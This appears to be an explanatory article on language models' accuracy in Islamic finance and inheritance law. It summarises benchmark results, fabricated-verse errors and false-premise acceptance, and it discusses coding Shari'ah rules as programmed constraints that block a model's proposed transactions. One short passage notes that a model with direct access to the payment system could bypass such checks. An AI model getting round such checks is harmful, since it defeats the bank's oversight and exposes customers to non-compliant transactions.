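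The next table gives the English results for all 304 questions, with no cue and with the strongest cue, a request for a Shari'ah-compliant option.

| Model | Islamic choices, no cue | Of these, wrong | Islamic choices, strongest cue | Of these, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84% | 10% | 99% | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 28% | 8% | 98% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 41% | 2% | 99% | 6% |
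| Gemma 3 27B | 4% | 33% | 96% | 57% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 8% | 36% | 97% | 66% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 9% | 46% | 91% | 69% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 13% | 71% | 70% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8% | 61% | 84% | 69% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3% | 60% | 63% | 75% |
| ALLaM 7B (Arabic) | 16% | 44% | 74% | 57% |
| Fanar 9B (Arabic) | 13% | 49% | 77% | 60% |
| SILMA 9B (Arabic) | 18% | 60% | 90% | 70% |

The researchers call the three models at the top frontier models, the most capable commercial ones. These models lost little or no accuracy when they moved to the Islamic framework, and Opus 4.5 improved slightly. Sonnet 4.5 had the highest error rate of the three, even though it wrote the incorrect answers itself. The two larger open-weight models, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen2.5 14B, chose the Islamic framework about 97% of the time and were wrong in 57% and 66% of those choices, respectively.

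Picking at random between the two Islamic answers would be wrong half the time, and with the cue all nine open-weight models did worse than that. The models must therefore have favored the incorrect answers, which were written to have that effect. So the 57% and 66% don't predict how often these models would mislead a customer who asked an open question. The figures are more relevant to checking contracts, where a bank may well find a clause that cites the right standard but puts the loss on the wrong party.

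Answer order also distorts the results of the smaller models. In Arabic, Llama 3.1 8B chose the correct Islamic answer 53% of the time when it was the second option and less than 1% of the time when it was in any other position. The researchers shuffled the options once per question and did not try all 24 orders, so they cannot fully separate knowledge of the rule from a tendency to pick a particular letter.

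### Does the cue do harm?

Elbadry and colleagues report that cultural cues make nine of the twelve models less accurate. On 48 questions about securities, for example, Gemma gave 43 correct answers without a cue and 19 when asked for a Shari'ah-compliant option.

But 42 of those 43 answers were Western, so they were correct under conventional rules but of no use to someone who wants a Shari'ah-compliant investment. For that customer, the cue raised the number of correct answers from 1 to 17, but it also raised the number of wrong answers presented as Islamic from 1 to 29. Those wrong answers put him in more danger because he probably would not recognize a false rule attributed to AAOIFI, whereas he would at least suspect a problem if an answer recommended an interest-bearing bond.

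Gemma's error rate across the whole test rose from 33% to 57% with the cue, but this is weak evidence that the cue itself causes mistakes. Without a cue, the model chose an Islamic answer for only about 12 of the 304 questions, so the 33% represents about four errors. More likely, the model had never learned most of the rules, and the cue revealed this.

Two control tests support that reading, showing that the open-weight models handle finance fairly well but not Shari'ah rules. On 41 questions about subjects that exist only in Islamic law, such as charitable endowments, the open-weight models were wrong in 52% to 58% of their Islamic choices, depending on the group of models, compared with 6% for the frontier models. On 64 questions that had only a conventional answer, the open-weight models were right 80% to 85% of the time.

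It is also possible that some models have learned the rule but fail to use it. The researchers examined the internal states of eight open-weight models on questions where a cue had turned a correct Western answer into an incorrect Islamic one. A language model processes its input in successive layers, and the researchers estimated which answer was ahead after each layer. In six models, the correct Islamic answer was ahead of the incorrect one in the earlier layers but fell behind later. In the two Gemma 3 models, it was never ahead. The researchers conclude that the six models suppress an answer they already have. However, the estimates only describe the pattern, and the experiment that altered the models' internal states showed where the switch to the Islamic framework happens but not why the models apply the wrong rule.

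### Which customers get an Islamic answer

In most of the cues, the customer did not say what he wanted. The share of Islamic answers still rose by an average of 49 percentage points after "I am a Muslim", 30 after the customer mentioned having paid zakat (the obligatory alms), 24 for a resident of Riyadh and 13 for a man with a name such as Abdullah. Customers who said they worked for a pension fund or hedge fund got about the same answers as those who said nothing about themselves.

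Some of these reactions are mistaken. After "I am a Christian", the two larger open-weight models chose Islamic answers more often for every type of product, by 14 to 37 points. The frontier models chose them less often, as one would expect. The models also responded almost the same way to Tehran and Riyadh, although Iran's banking system is entirely Islamic and Saudi Arabia also licenses conventional banks. But the prompts only named the cities and did not ask about the law, so this result shows how the models react to a place name and does not test their knowledge of the rules there.

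An Islamic bank can avoid this guesswork by telling its chatbot which framework, school and country to follow, but the chatbot can still make errors within that framework. Across eight cues, ranging from very strong to barely noticeable, the open-weight models' Islamic Fake Rate stayed between 52% and 68%. Arabic training did not solve the problem either. The only improvement was in gold trading, where asking in Arabic for a Shari'ah-compliant option lowered the three Arabic models' error rates by about 16 points. Elbadry and colleagues suggest that the models do better on gold because its rules are especially well codified. They also advise against letting any model below the frontier group give Islamic financial advice unless a qualified adviser reviews it.

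### Concepts, conditions and false premises

In *SAHM*, two annotators examined 500 wrong answers to find out what kinds of mistakes models make. Misunderstood concepts and wrong rulings made up 58.5% of the errors, fabricated evidence 11.4%, other invented content 9.3% and calculation mistakes 0.3%. In one case of fabricated evidence, Gemma 3 27B declared a permissible transaction forbidden and supported this with a misworded saying of the Prophet.

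The exact percentages may not be reliable. The paper's appendix gives 12.1% for fabricated evidence, and 0.3% of 500 answers would be one and a half answers. The sample also mixes fatwas with accounting and business questions, and a separate review of GPT-5's accounting errors attributed 20% of them to calculation. Models still seem to choose the wrong rule more often than they miscalculate.

Disagreement among schools of law can explain only a small part of the low scores. According to *SAHM*, recognised schools differ substantially on 14.4% of the fatwa questions, but on only 9% of those about murabaha and 8% of those about riba. For disputed questions, the reference answer lists the valid alternatives, and the grading accepts any of them.

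*IslamicLegalBench* (Elmahjub, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) covers more schools and more kinds of task. Its 718 test items are based on 38 legal texts that span 1,200 years and seven schools, four Sunni and three Shi'i. The 13 tasks range from recalling who wrote a book to identifying the 'illa (legal reason) of a ruling and extending it to a new case by analogy. Nine leading models had to answer from memory, and OpenAI's o3 graded the answers. The best model answered 67.65% of the items correctly and hallucinated in 21.25%. A hallucination here could be an invented ruling or an opinion credited to the wrong scholar. Several models got less than 35% right and hallucinated in more than 55% of their answers.

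Hallucination rates reached 73% on tasks of moderate difficulty, such as listing the conditions of a contract. The models did better on the tasks that human experts consider hardest, which include identifying an 'illa, the reason for a rule. Elmahjub and colleagues explain that listing conditions requires exact knowledge of a text, whereas a model can get through an advanced question with general reasoning and fluent prose. Grading may also contribute, since a judge can spot a missing condition more easily than an error in a vague argument about an 'illa.

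A bank's chatbot may explain quite well why Islam permits trade and forbids riba, but leave out one of the conditions that make a particular sale valid. Customers may then trust the incomplete list of conditions because the explanation was good.

The researchers also showed the models a few worked examples before each question, but only two of the nine improved by more than one percentage point. Elmahjub and colleagues conclude that the models lack the necessary knowledge and that developers should train them on much larger collections of Islamic legal texts. Such training may help, but the models had no texts to consult, so the experiment does not measure how well they would do if given the relevant AAOIFI standard.

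Some test questions contained a false premise. A banking example would be "Since a bank may raise the price of a murabaha when the customer pays late, how much may it add?" The right response is that the bank may not raise the price at all. Six of the nine models accepted false premises in more than 40% of cases, and the worst did so in 86%. Worked examples raised acceptance by 3.5 points. Models that accepted more false premises tended to score lower overall (correlation −0.87), which suggests that they often accept the mistake because they lack knowledge of the rule. Customers often ask such questions, since people who know the rule have less reason to ask.

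### Right shares for the wrong reasons

Models have scored better on inheritance than on any other part of Islamic law. Its rules are strict and each problem has a numerical answer, though it is not part of finance. The Qur'an gives certain relatives fixed fractions of an estate, and jurists worked out what to do when the fractions don't add up to one. Suppose a man leaves $27,000 to his father, his mother, his wife and four daughters. Their shares are 1/6, 1/6, 1/8 and 2/3, which add up to 27/24, so everyone's share shrinks in proportion. The wife gets 3/27 of the estate, or $3,000, instead of the $3,375 that a full eighth would give her.

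*Assessing Large Language Models on Islamic Legal Reasoning* (2025) tested seven models on 1,000 such problems in Arabic, half beginner-level and half advanced. Each problem had six options, so guessing would be right about 17% of the time. The models also had to justify their choices.

| Model | Beginner | Advanced | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 94.4% | 92.4% | 93.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (preview) | 91.6% | 89.6% | 90.6% |
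| GPT-4.5 | 86.8% | 61.2% | 74.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 57.8% | 39.8% | 48.8% |
| Fanar | 60.4% | 35.8% | 48.1% |
| Mistral Saba 24B | 58.6% | 30.4% | 44.5% |
| ALLaM 7B | 58.0% | 27.8% | 42.9% |

The two leaders are reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. They lost only two points on the advanced problems, where GPT-4.5 lost more than 25. This is good evidence that language models can apply a long chain of exact rules. But some of the success may come from memory, because the questions derive from fatwas on IslamWeb, which developers have presumably used as training data. SAHM took some of its fatwas from the same site. High scores on these published cases are therefore weaker evidence of competence than the same scores on new cases would be.

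Experts then examined 142 problems that all the models scoring below 50% had got wrong. For Llama, Fanar and ALLaM, between 38% and 48% of the errors came from misapplying the legal rules, for example by giving an heir the wrong fixed share. Another 44% to 54% came from failing to adjust the shares when they did not add up to one. Simple arithmetic mistakes accounted for about 4%, which agrees with SAHM's finding that calculation is rarely the main problem. Gemini answered all but 13 of the 142 correctly.

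The justifications show how little a correct number can prove. In one problem, a woman dies and leaves a husband, two sons and two daughters, and the question asks for one daughter's share. Say the estate is worth $80,000. The husband gets a quarter because there are children, and each son gets twice as much as each daughter. Llama gave the husband half the estate and divided the rest equally between the sons and the daughters:

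| Heir | Correct amount | Amount under Llama's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Husband | $20,000 | $40,000 |
| Each son | $20,000 | $10,000 |
| Each daughter | $10,000 | $10,000 |

Llama calculated the daughter's share correctly but got everyone else's wrong, and it supported its reasoning with a verse that does not exist in the Qur'an. The study rightly lists this case among the errors, but a test that checked only the daughter's share would miss it.

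In another problem, a man leaves 24,000 to his wife, daughter, mother and sister. The wife is owed an eighth because he has a child. ALLaM gave the correct fraction but said the reason was that there is no child. It then calculated an eighth of 24,000 as 6,000 instead of 3,000.

These two cases show why a bank testing a system should check its reasoning as well as its final figure. A model that gives the wife an eighth for ALLaM's reason will give the wrong share to a childless man's widow, who is owed a quarter. The experts selected the 142 problems because models had failed them, so measuring how often models make a correct choice for a bad reason would require a different sample.

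Inheritance rules are exact enough that programmers automated them before today's language models existed. *Assessing Large Language Models on Islamic Legal Reasoning* cites a rule-based program from 2016 that calculates the basic shares. The program depends on someone entering the heirs correctly, but it cannot invent a Qur'anic verse to justify its answer.

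## Rules written into programs

An inheritance calculator works because programmers have turned the inheritance rules into conditions that a computer can test. A bank can do the same with some of the rules on sales, partnerships and shares, and can test an AI model's proposed actions against them before any money moves. A *programmed constraint* is a condition that ordinary code enforces by blocking any action the model proposes that does not meet it.

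### Instructions and constraints

Writing the rule into the prompt, the text that a model receives before it answers, takes less work than writing it into a program. The prompt might include the instruction "Never sell goods that the bank does not yet own." A model will usually follow such an instruction, but it receives the instruction as text alongside the customer's messages, and nothing forces its output to comply. The bank can only measure how often it does. If a model complies 99.8% of the time and arranges 10,000 sales a year, about 20 sales will break the rule.

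*MAWARITH* (Bouchekif, Gaben and colleagues, 2026) reports that models ignored instructions in a test on Islamic inheritance. The prompt listed every type of heir and told the models to choose only from that list and copy each name exactly. Some models still replaced names with synonyms or split one heir into two. Gemini 2.5 Flash rarely made such mistakes, but the others often did. A few lines of code could have caught the synonyms by comparing each name with the list.

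In a bank, a programmed constraint would work roughly like this:

1. The model proposes an action in a fixed format, such as "sell car 4471 to customer 208 for $23,000".
2. A separate program looks up the relevant facts in the bank's records, including who owns the car and when the bank took possession of it.
3. The program tests every condition. If one fails or a record is missing, it refuses the action and returns the reason.
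4. If every condition holds, the program carries out the sale.

The program has to take its facts from the records, not from the model, which might report that the bank owns a car it has only ordered. The model also must not have another way to reach the payment system or change the records. If it has that system's password, it can bypass the check.

The constraint covers only what the system does, so a chatbot may still tell a customer that he owes a $50 late fee, even though the code prevents the bank from collecting it. He might then pay it himself by bank transfer.

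### A murabaha in five steps

A murabaha's validity depends on the order of events, so programmers can write it as a *state machine*, in which a transaction is always in exactly one state and the code allows only certain moves to the next. The conditions in this table come from the text of AAOIFI's murabaha standard on IslamicMarkets.

| Step | What the code checks before it allows the step |
|---|---|
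| Promise | The customer has not already bought the goods and does not own more than half of the supplier; the goods are not gold, silver or currency |
| Purchase | The contract with the supplier names the bank, or an agent acting for it, as the buyer |
| Possession | The bank has received the goods or a document that gives it control of them |
| Sale | The bank already has possession, the customer has accepted, and the cost, profit and price are fixed |
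| Instalments | The total due does not exceed the agreed price |

Suppose the customer promises on Monday to buy the $20,000 car for $23,000. The bank buys it from the dealer on Tuesday, but the dealer will not deliver it until Thursday. On Wednesday the model proposes the sale to the customer. The code rejects the proposal because the transaction is still in the "purchase" state, even if the customer has asked for a quick decision. Once the dealer delivers the car on Thursday, the model can propose the sale again.

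Under AAOIFI's standard, the bank can take possession of the car without physically receiving it. It has *constructive possession* if the supplier puts the car at its disposal, so that it can deal with the car as it likes. For goods on the international market, a bill of lading, the document a carrier issues for a shipment, is enough. The code can therefore check for a short list of documents instead of judging what possession means.

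AAOIFI forbids the bank to treat the murabaha as concluded merely because it has taken possession of the car. The code therefore must not complete the sale as soon as the dealer's delivery record arrives. It has to wait for the customer's acceptance, and until then the car remains the bank's responsibility.

Code can also be too strict. Locking the price at $23,000 forever would prevent late-payment charges, but it would also block a reduction that AAOIFI requires. If the dealer later gives the bank a discount on the car, the bank must reduce the customer's price in proportion. A 5% discount saves the bank $1,000 and should lower the price by $1,150, to $21,850. The code should therefore let the price fall but not rise.

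### Dividing profit and loss

Musharaka partnerships require a different kind of check. Suppose Amina puts $60,000 into a print shop and Yusuf puts in $40,000. They agree to divide profits equally. If the shop earns $10,000, each receives $5,000. If it loses $10,000, Amina bears $6,000 and Yusuf bears $4,000, because losses must follow capital:

Partner's loss = total loss × partner's capital ÷ total capital

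A program that used the profit ratio for both profits and losses would charge Yusuf $5,000, including $1,000 of Amina's share of the loss. The bank's code can compare every proposed division of a loss with the formula and reject any contract that sets a different ratio.

Under the AAOIFI standard on IslamicMarkets' *Sharikah Musharakah and Modern Corporations*, a partner's share of the profit may exceed his share of the capital unless he is a *sleeping partner*, one who stays out of the management. Yusuf supplied 40% of the capital and receives 50% of the profit, so the contract must not make him a sleeping partner. The test depends on what the contract stipulates, so a partner who has kept his right to take part may receive the extra share even if he never does any work. The code therefore does not need data on who actually worked.

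A guaranteed return breaks the rule on sharing profit. If the contract promised Yusuf 8% a year on his capital, or $3,200, the code should reject it. Some guarantees are harder to recognise from their wording. For example, a clause might give Yusuf half the profit or $3,200, whichever is greater. At a profit of $20,000, each partner gets $10,000, and nothing looks wrong. At a profit of $3,000, Yusuf still gets $3,200, so Amina has to pay the extra $200 herself. The code can detect this by calculating the payments for a range of profits and losses before anyone signs.

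This method also avoids rejecting lawful contracts. The partners may agree, for example, to divide profits equally up to $50,000 and give everything above that to Amina. A program that required one fixed percentage would block this clause, though AAOIFI permits it. A simulation would show that Yusuf still shares in any profit the shop makes.

The rule on losses has wide support. The Central Bank of Bahrain's *CM-8.4 Musharaka* requires partners to share losses in proportion to their capital and forbids them to agree otherwise. The musharaka standard of TKBB, the association of Turkey's Islamic banks, does the same and also prohibits profit guarantees. A bank operating in both countries could use the same code to calculate losses.

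Even this rule has an exception, because Amina may volunteer to bear Yusuf's $4,000 as well after a loss, provided that she did not commit to it in advance. Code that enforced the 60/40 division in every case would block this gift. The program should enforce the ratio in the contract and record a later gift separately, with someone confirming that it was voluntary.

### Screening shares

Share screening looks like the easiest rule to program, since it consists mostly of fractions. In AAOIFI's *Financial Paper (Shares and Bonds)* (2021), the text of a standard adopted in 2004, the starting point is that nobody may buy shares in a company that sometimes deals in riba, even if its main business is lawful. AAOIFI makes an exception for companies that meet these conditions:

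- the company's founding document does not list dealing in interest or in prohibited goods among its objectives;
- its interest-bearing debt does not exceed 30% of its market value;
- its interest-earning deposits do not exceed 30% of its market value;
- its income from prohibited sources does not exceed 5% of its total income.

AAOIFI adds that borrowing at interest remains prohibited whatever the amount. The 30% limit only determines when an investor may hold the share.

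Suppose a company has $280 million of debt and a market value of $1,000 million. Its ratio is 28%, so it passes. Investors then become pessimistic about its industry, and its market value falls to $900 million. The ratio rises to 31.1% and the company fails, although it has not borrowed more. AAOIFI requires investors to observe the conditions for as long as they hold the share, so the program has to repeat the test after the purchase.

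Index providers soften this effect by averaging market values over time. Under S&P Dow Jones Indices' *S&P Shariah Indices Compliance Criteria Methodology Update* (2026), debt must be less than 30% of the average market value over 36 months, down from 33% before 21 September 2026. The company's *Dow Jones Islamic Market Indices Compliance Criteria Methodology Update* (2026) made the same cut for a second family of indices, which uses a 24-month average. Both families also gained a 30% limit on cash and interest-bearing securities.

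Other rule sets divide by a different figure, such as total assets. Business Recorder's *SECP tightens Shariah criteria, aligns Islamic screening with global benchmarks* (2026) reports that Pakistan's securities regulator lowered the debt limit for one of its stock indices from 37% to 33% of total assets. The table applies the four tests to the same company one month after its market value fell, assuming total assets of $800 million and a steady market value of $1,000 million before the fall.

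| Rule set | Debt limit | Debt divided by | Ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAOIFI | At most 30% | Market value | 31.1% | Fails |
| S&P Shariah Indices | Under 30% | 36-month average market value | 28.1% | Passes |
| Dow Jones Islamic Market | Under 30% | 24-month average market value | 28.1% | Passes |
| Pakistan's PSX-KMI All Share | 33% | Total assets | 35.0% | Fails |

If the market value stayed at $900 million, the company would reach 30% after 16 months on the 24-month average and after 24 months on the 36-month average. Even then it would not leave the index at once, because a company that passed the last evaluation keeps its status if it is no more than two percentage points over the limit, unless it exceeds the limit three times in a row. The buffer also applies to entry, so a company that failed the last evaluation and now has a ratio of 29% has to pass three consecutive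 evaluations to get in. Two companies with identical accounts can therefore have a different status, so the program needs their evaluation history as well as their current figures.

Of the 21,299 stocks that S&P Dow Jones Indices screened for the S&P family in July 2026, 11,661 complied under the old limits and 9,809 under the new ones. A portfolio program that still used the old limits would accept up to 1,852 stocks that the index now excludes, without producing an error message.

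Programmers can also copy a limit incorrectly. *Computational Implementation of AAOIFI Standard 21 for US Public Equities* (2026), a study posted online, describes a program that screens about 12,500 American stocks. The program is supposed to apply AAOIFI's standard but sets the debt limit at 33% of market value instead of 30%. A company with debt equal to 32% of its market value would therefore pass, although it fails under the standard. The program will repeat this mistake for every company between the two limits. But anyone who compares the code with the standard can find the wrong number and correct it once, whereas a language model's errors are rarely that easy to locate.

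A company that passes the screen may still have some prohibited income, and a shareholder has to give up his part of it. This calculation is also simple. If a company has 100 million shares and earned $2 million in interest, the prohibited income is two cents a share, so an investor who holds 5,000 shares at the end of the financial period must give up $100. This applies even if the company made a loss or paid no dividend, but an investor who sold his shares before the end of the period owes nothing.

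### Inheritance, the best-tested case

Banks have published little about how well their coded rules work. The evidence is better for inheritance, where researchers have compared language models with a rule-based calculator on hundreds of cases. Bouchekif and colleagues used an online calculator to produce the answers for MAWARITH, their collection of 12,500 Arabic inheritance problems. Experts in Islamic studies added explanations, and Gemini 2.5 Pro made the style consistent. The problems follow the majority opinion among jurists.

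Solving an inheritance problem takes four stages. Suppose a man leaves $60,000 and is survived by his mother, his father and four maternal half-sisters.

1. *Heirs.* The solver identifies the relatives who inherit and those whom a closer relative blocks. The father blocks the half-sisters, so only the parents inherit.
2. *Shares.* The mother would normally receive a third. Because the dead man had several siblings, she receives a sixth, even though those siblings inherit nothing. The father takes the remainder.
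3. *Adjustment.* If the fixed shares add up to more than the estate, everyone's share shrinks. If they add up to less and nobody is entitled to the remainder, the surplus usually goes back to the heirs in proportion. Neither adjustment applies here.
4. *Final distribution.* The mother receives $10,000 and the father receives $50,000.

Some models identified the right heirs in a case like this but gave the mother a third ($20,000). They quoted the Qur'anic verse that grants her that share but missed the exception in the same verse.

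The metric, called MIR-E, gives partial credit for each stage:

MIR-E = 0.3 × heirs + 0.3 × shares + 0.1 × adjustment + 0.3 × final distribution

Each component runs from 0 to 1. A model that named the right heirs but gave the mother $20,000 and the father $40,000 would score 0.3, although both amounts are wrong. The metric is also lenient about shares, which are fractions between 0 and 1. It counts an error of up to 0.1 as correct. Taken literally, this means a model could give a widow a sixth of an $80,000 estate instead of an eighth, overpaying her by $3,333, and lose no points for her share.

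The table shows the results for the 500 test cases. The last two columns count the cases in which a model made no mistake that the metric would detect.

| Model | MIR-E | Cases with the right heirs | Cases with the right heirs and shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.901 | 390 | 373 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.437 | 122 | 59 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.391 | 108 | 26 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.390 | 74 | 26 |
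| Fanar-Sadiq (Islamic version of Fanar) | 0.368 | 64 | 36 |
| Fanar-C-2 27B | 0.328 | 44 | 12 |

Gemini scored 0.901, but it got the heirs and shares right in only about three quarters of the cases. The other models did much worse. Part of the reason may be that each model had only 4,096 tokens (word fragments) of working space, which is little for models that reason at length.

A calculator would score 1.0 on this test, but only because the answer key was generated by a calculator, so the score would not prove that the calculator is free of errors. Still, once someone fixes a mistake in its rules, it will not come back when a customer words his question differently.

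### How the QIAS 2026 winner used its calculator

QIAS 2026 was a contest in solving Arabic inheritance problems. *CVPD at QIAS 2026* (Swaileh, Zighem and colleagues, 2026) describes the winning system, which scored 0.935. It combined a language model with a rule-based calculator. The researchers used the calculator beforehand to produce about 100,000 solved examples, but not to solve the contest problems. For each new problem, the system fetched the most similar examples and gave them to Qwen3.5 9B, a small open-weight model, which wrote the answer.

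Ordinary code checked whether the answer had the required fields, whether each field contained the right type of data and a permitted label, and whether the shares added up to between 95% and 105% of the estate.

On its own, the same model had scored 0.347 on 200 practice problems. The two scores are not strictly comparable because the problems differ, but the gap is too large for that to explain. Solved examples and format checks evidently help a small model a great deal. How much each contributed is harder to tell, because the researchers did not report the contest score without the examples or without the checks. The result also does not prove that the winner beat Gemini's 0.901 in *MAWARITH*, since Swaileh and colleagues describe a version of MIR-E with different weights.

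The final check would be too weak for a bank. Llama's division of the $80,000 estate in the last section would pass even though it gave the husband twice what he was owed, because the amounts add up to exactly 100%. An answer that left $4,000 of the estate undistributed would also pass. If the model omitted a less important field, such as the list of blocked heirs, the code filled in a default value instead of rejecting the answer. That makes sense in a contest, where an incomplete answer can still earn points, but a bank should stop the transaction when information is missing.

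Swaileh and colleagues attribute 42% of the remaining errors to the rules on blocking, 31% to arithmetic with fractions, 18% to the reduction of shares that exceed the estate, and 9% to formatting. A calculator that solved the actual case could prevent nearly all of these errors if it had the right heirs and a complete set of rules. The language model would only have to turn the customer's story into a list of relatives. The runner-up, which scored 0.931, may have worked this way, since its paper's title refers to decoupling language extraction from mathematical logic.

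The second design is safer for a bank. A model can still misread the customer, but the bank can show him the list of relatives and ask him to confirm it. Few customers could check a calculation of which heirs are blocked, but most can check the list because they know facts such as whether the deceased had a son.

### Smart contracts

A *smart contract* is a program that carries out an agreement automatically when its conditions are met. It usually runs on a blockchain, a shared record that many computers keep and no single party can easily change. Smart contracts are attractive for Islamic finance because neither the bank nor an AI model could skip a step. A musharaka contract could divide each month's profit without anyone having to approve the payments.

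Jurists have not settled whether smart contracts are valid. *Smart Contracts* (2019), Resolution No. 230 of the International Islamic Fiqh Academy, describes them but neither approves nor forbids them, so a company cannot correctly cite it as approval of its product. The Academy postponed its ruling until it had held a specialised symposium and adopted a resolution on cryptocurrencies, which smart contracts generally use. It confirmed that its 1990 resolution on contracts made through modern means of communication covers electronic contracts that are independent of smart contracts. The Academy's 2025 resolution on AI lists Resolution 230 among the texts reviewed but does not add a ruling on smart contracts.

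Automatic execution can itself break a rule. In a murabaha, the developers would have to make the smart contract wait for the customer to accept, instead of selling him the car as soon as the bank takes possession.

Developers would also have to plan for reversals. Suppose the bank discovers after the sale that the customer secretly owned the dealership. Under AAOIFI's standard the transaction is void, because the customer has in effect bought back his own car. In an ordinary database, an authorised employee can cancel the remaining instalments and correct the record. On a blockchain, this may be impossible unless the developers included a way to do it and decided who may use it. But a person with the power to reverse a void sale might also be able to reverse a valid one, so the bank and the customer would still have to trust that person.

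The blockchain seems to add little to a sale between one bank and one customer. The five steps of the murabaha can run on the bank's existing systems, where the code blocks an early sale just as effectively. A shared record may be more useful when several banks finance the same purchase and none of them wants another to keep the books.

### What code cannot check

A program checks records, which can be false. An employee who wants to close a sale before the weekend might mark the car as delivered when it is still with the dealer. The program would then allow the sale because the records show that possession came first. A bank can make this harder by requiring a delivery record directly from the dealer, or by barring the employee who arranges a sale from confirming possession. These steps reduce the risk, but the program still depends on someone's report of what happened to the car. A smart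 contract has the same weakness, since a blockchain can preserve a false delivery record as securely as a true one.

An AI model can also supply the false input. In one *MAWARITH* problem, a man leaves two brothers, five sisters, a grandfather and four daughters of a son's son. The great-granddaughters should share two thirds of the estate, the grandfather should receive a sixth, and the brothers and sisters should divide the last sixth. Some models misread the Arabic phrase for the great-granddaughters as two kinds of heir, four daughters of a son and a separate son. Given that list, a calculator would correctly apply the rules and award the grandfather his sixth, the nonexistent son the rest, and the other eleven heirs nothing. Checking the input against a list of permitted heirs would not catch the error, because a son is a permitted heir.

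Other rules contain *open-textured* terms, words that take judgement to apply to a new case. Under AAOIFI's murabaha standard, the bank should not appoint the customer as its agent to buy the car except in "dire need". If it does appoint him, some time must pass between his purchase for the bank and his purchase from the bank, but AAOIFI does not specify how long. In a musharaka, a partner has to make good another partner's loss only if he caused it through misconduct, negligence or breach of contract. Someone has to judge whether Yusuf was negligent when he left the print shop's heating on overnight, because a program cannot look up the answer in a database.

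Programmers can deal with such terms in several ways, each with a drawback. One is to replace the term with a number, as AAOIFI does when it bars a customer from using murabaha to buy from a supplier he owns more than half of. The number is easy to check, but a customer who owns 49% of the supplier will pass. A transaction may satisfy every such test and still defeat the purpose of the rule.

Programmers can also have the program stop and wait for a person to decide. If the dealer is the customer's brother, AAOIFI requires the bank to verify that the sale is not fictitious. The program can check for the family relationship and block the sale until an employee has investigated. This works well if the program stops a few sales a week, but if it stops half of them, the employee will soon start approving them without investigating.

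The third option is to let an AI model decide whether the sale looks fictitious. This is fast and may be fairly accurate, but it removes the advantage of a programmed constraint. The code will still block every sale that the model labels fictitious, but the label may be wrong, so the bank again has to measure an error rate.

Share screening uses numerical ratios, but it also contains open-textured terms. If a company does not properly disclose where some of its income comes from, AAOIFI requires the investor to make more effort to find out. S&P Dow Jones Indices exempts companies that operate entirely according to the Shari'ah from its financial ratios. It lists some signs of such a company, such as having a Shari'ah board, but treats the list as incomplete and reviews each case individually.

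Programmers cannot write conditions for cases they have not thought of. Calculators and datasets usually cover common situations first. *MAWARITH* does not yet include cases with missing heirs, relatives who die one after another, or a pregnant widow. Swaileh and colleagues also acknowledge that their rules do not cover all the major Sunni schools or the inheritance laws of different countries.

Suppose a man dies, leaving $24,000, a pregnant wife and his father. A calculator with no field for pregnancy will give the wife a quarter, or $6,000, and the father the remaining $18,000. If a son is then born alive, the wife should receive $3,000, the father $4,000 and the son $17,000. By then the father may have spent the money. The program could have prevented this by not dividing the estate before the birth, but only if its programmer had thought to include a question about pregnancy.

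## Contracts that satisfy the rules and defeat their purpose

A bank can keep honest records, check every condition of every sale, and still end up with something very close to a loan at interest. Jurists knew this problem long before computers. They call a lawful-looking arrangement that gets around a prohibition a *hila* (plural *hiyal*), or legal stratagem.

### Exits and tricks

The standard example is *'inah*. Karim needs $10,000. Omar sells him a load of cloth for $11,000, due in a year, and immediately buys it back for $10,000 in cash. Omar has his cloth back, and Karim has $10,000 and a debt of $11,000. Each sale could be valid on its own, but together they amount to a loan at 10% interest, and most jurists forbid the combination.

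If Karim instead sells the cloth to a stranger in the market, the arrangement is tawarruq, which most jurists allow. AAOIFI's Shari'ah Standard No. 30, issued in 2006 and transcribed with its appendix in IM Research's *Monetization (Tawarruq)*, sets conditions for it. The appendix describes tawarruq as a way out for people who want to avoid riba, whereas it describes 'inah as a trick for practising riba. It names two dissenters, Ibn Taymiyyah and Ibn al-Qayyim, who considered tawarruq forbidden or at least objectionable.

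Karim expects the same cash and the same debt in both cases, but in tawarruq Omar really parts with his cloth and Karim has to find a buyer. Karim may get only $9,400 for it, or decide to keep it and make shirts. Jurists who judge by form are satisfied if each sale meets its conditions. Those who judge by substance look at what Karim wanted and got, which is money now in return for more money later.

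Neither form nor substance is enough by itself to judge a contract. Judging by form alone gives little reason to forbid 'inah if the parties never wrote the second sale into the first. Judging by substance alone, if that means only the payments, would also rule out the murabaha on the car.

### Metal bought for $11,000 and sold for $10,000

Islamic banks have turned tawarruq into a standard product. In *organised tawarruq*, the customer doesn't look for a buyer, because the bank arranges both sales:

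| Step | What happens | Who owns the metal | Customer's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The bank buys aluminium from broker A for $10,000 in cash | Bank | – |
| 2 | The bank sells it to the customer for $11,000, due in a year | Customer | Owes $11,000 |
| 3 | The bank's agent sells it for the customer to broker B for $10,000 in cash | Broker B | Has $10,000, owes $11,000 |
| 4 | A year later, the customer pays the bank | Broker B | Has paid $11,000 |

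In organised tawarruq, the customer never sees the aluminium. *Organised tawarruq in Islamic law* (2007) quotes a Saudi bank telling customers its help is convenient "so you can get the proceeds in your account quickly".

A program that checks only the murabaha rules would approve all of this, because the bank and then the customer each owned the metal before selling it, and the debt never rises above $11,000.

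AAOIFI's conditions for tawarruq are stricter:

- the bank must sell a real, identified commodity, and the customer must take possession of it, actually or constructively;
- the commodity must go to a third party, and may not return to the original seller by agreement, collusion or custom;
- no document, procedure or habit may link the two sales so that the customer loses his right to receive the commodity;
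- the customer must sell it himself or through his own agent. The bank may not act as his agent or arrange one for him, unless regulations let him sell only through the bank.

Under the last condition, the transaction in the table normally fails, because the bank's agent made the sale. A programmer could easily add a check for this. The bank might then build an app that shows the customer one recommended broker and a "sell now" button. The customer now sells the metal himself, but the app may still link the two sales by procedure. That depends on whether he could realistically have done anything else, which the bank's database doesn't record.

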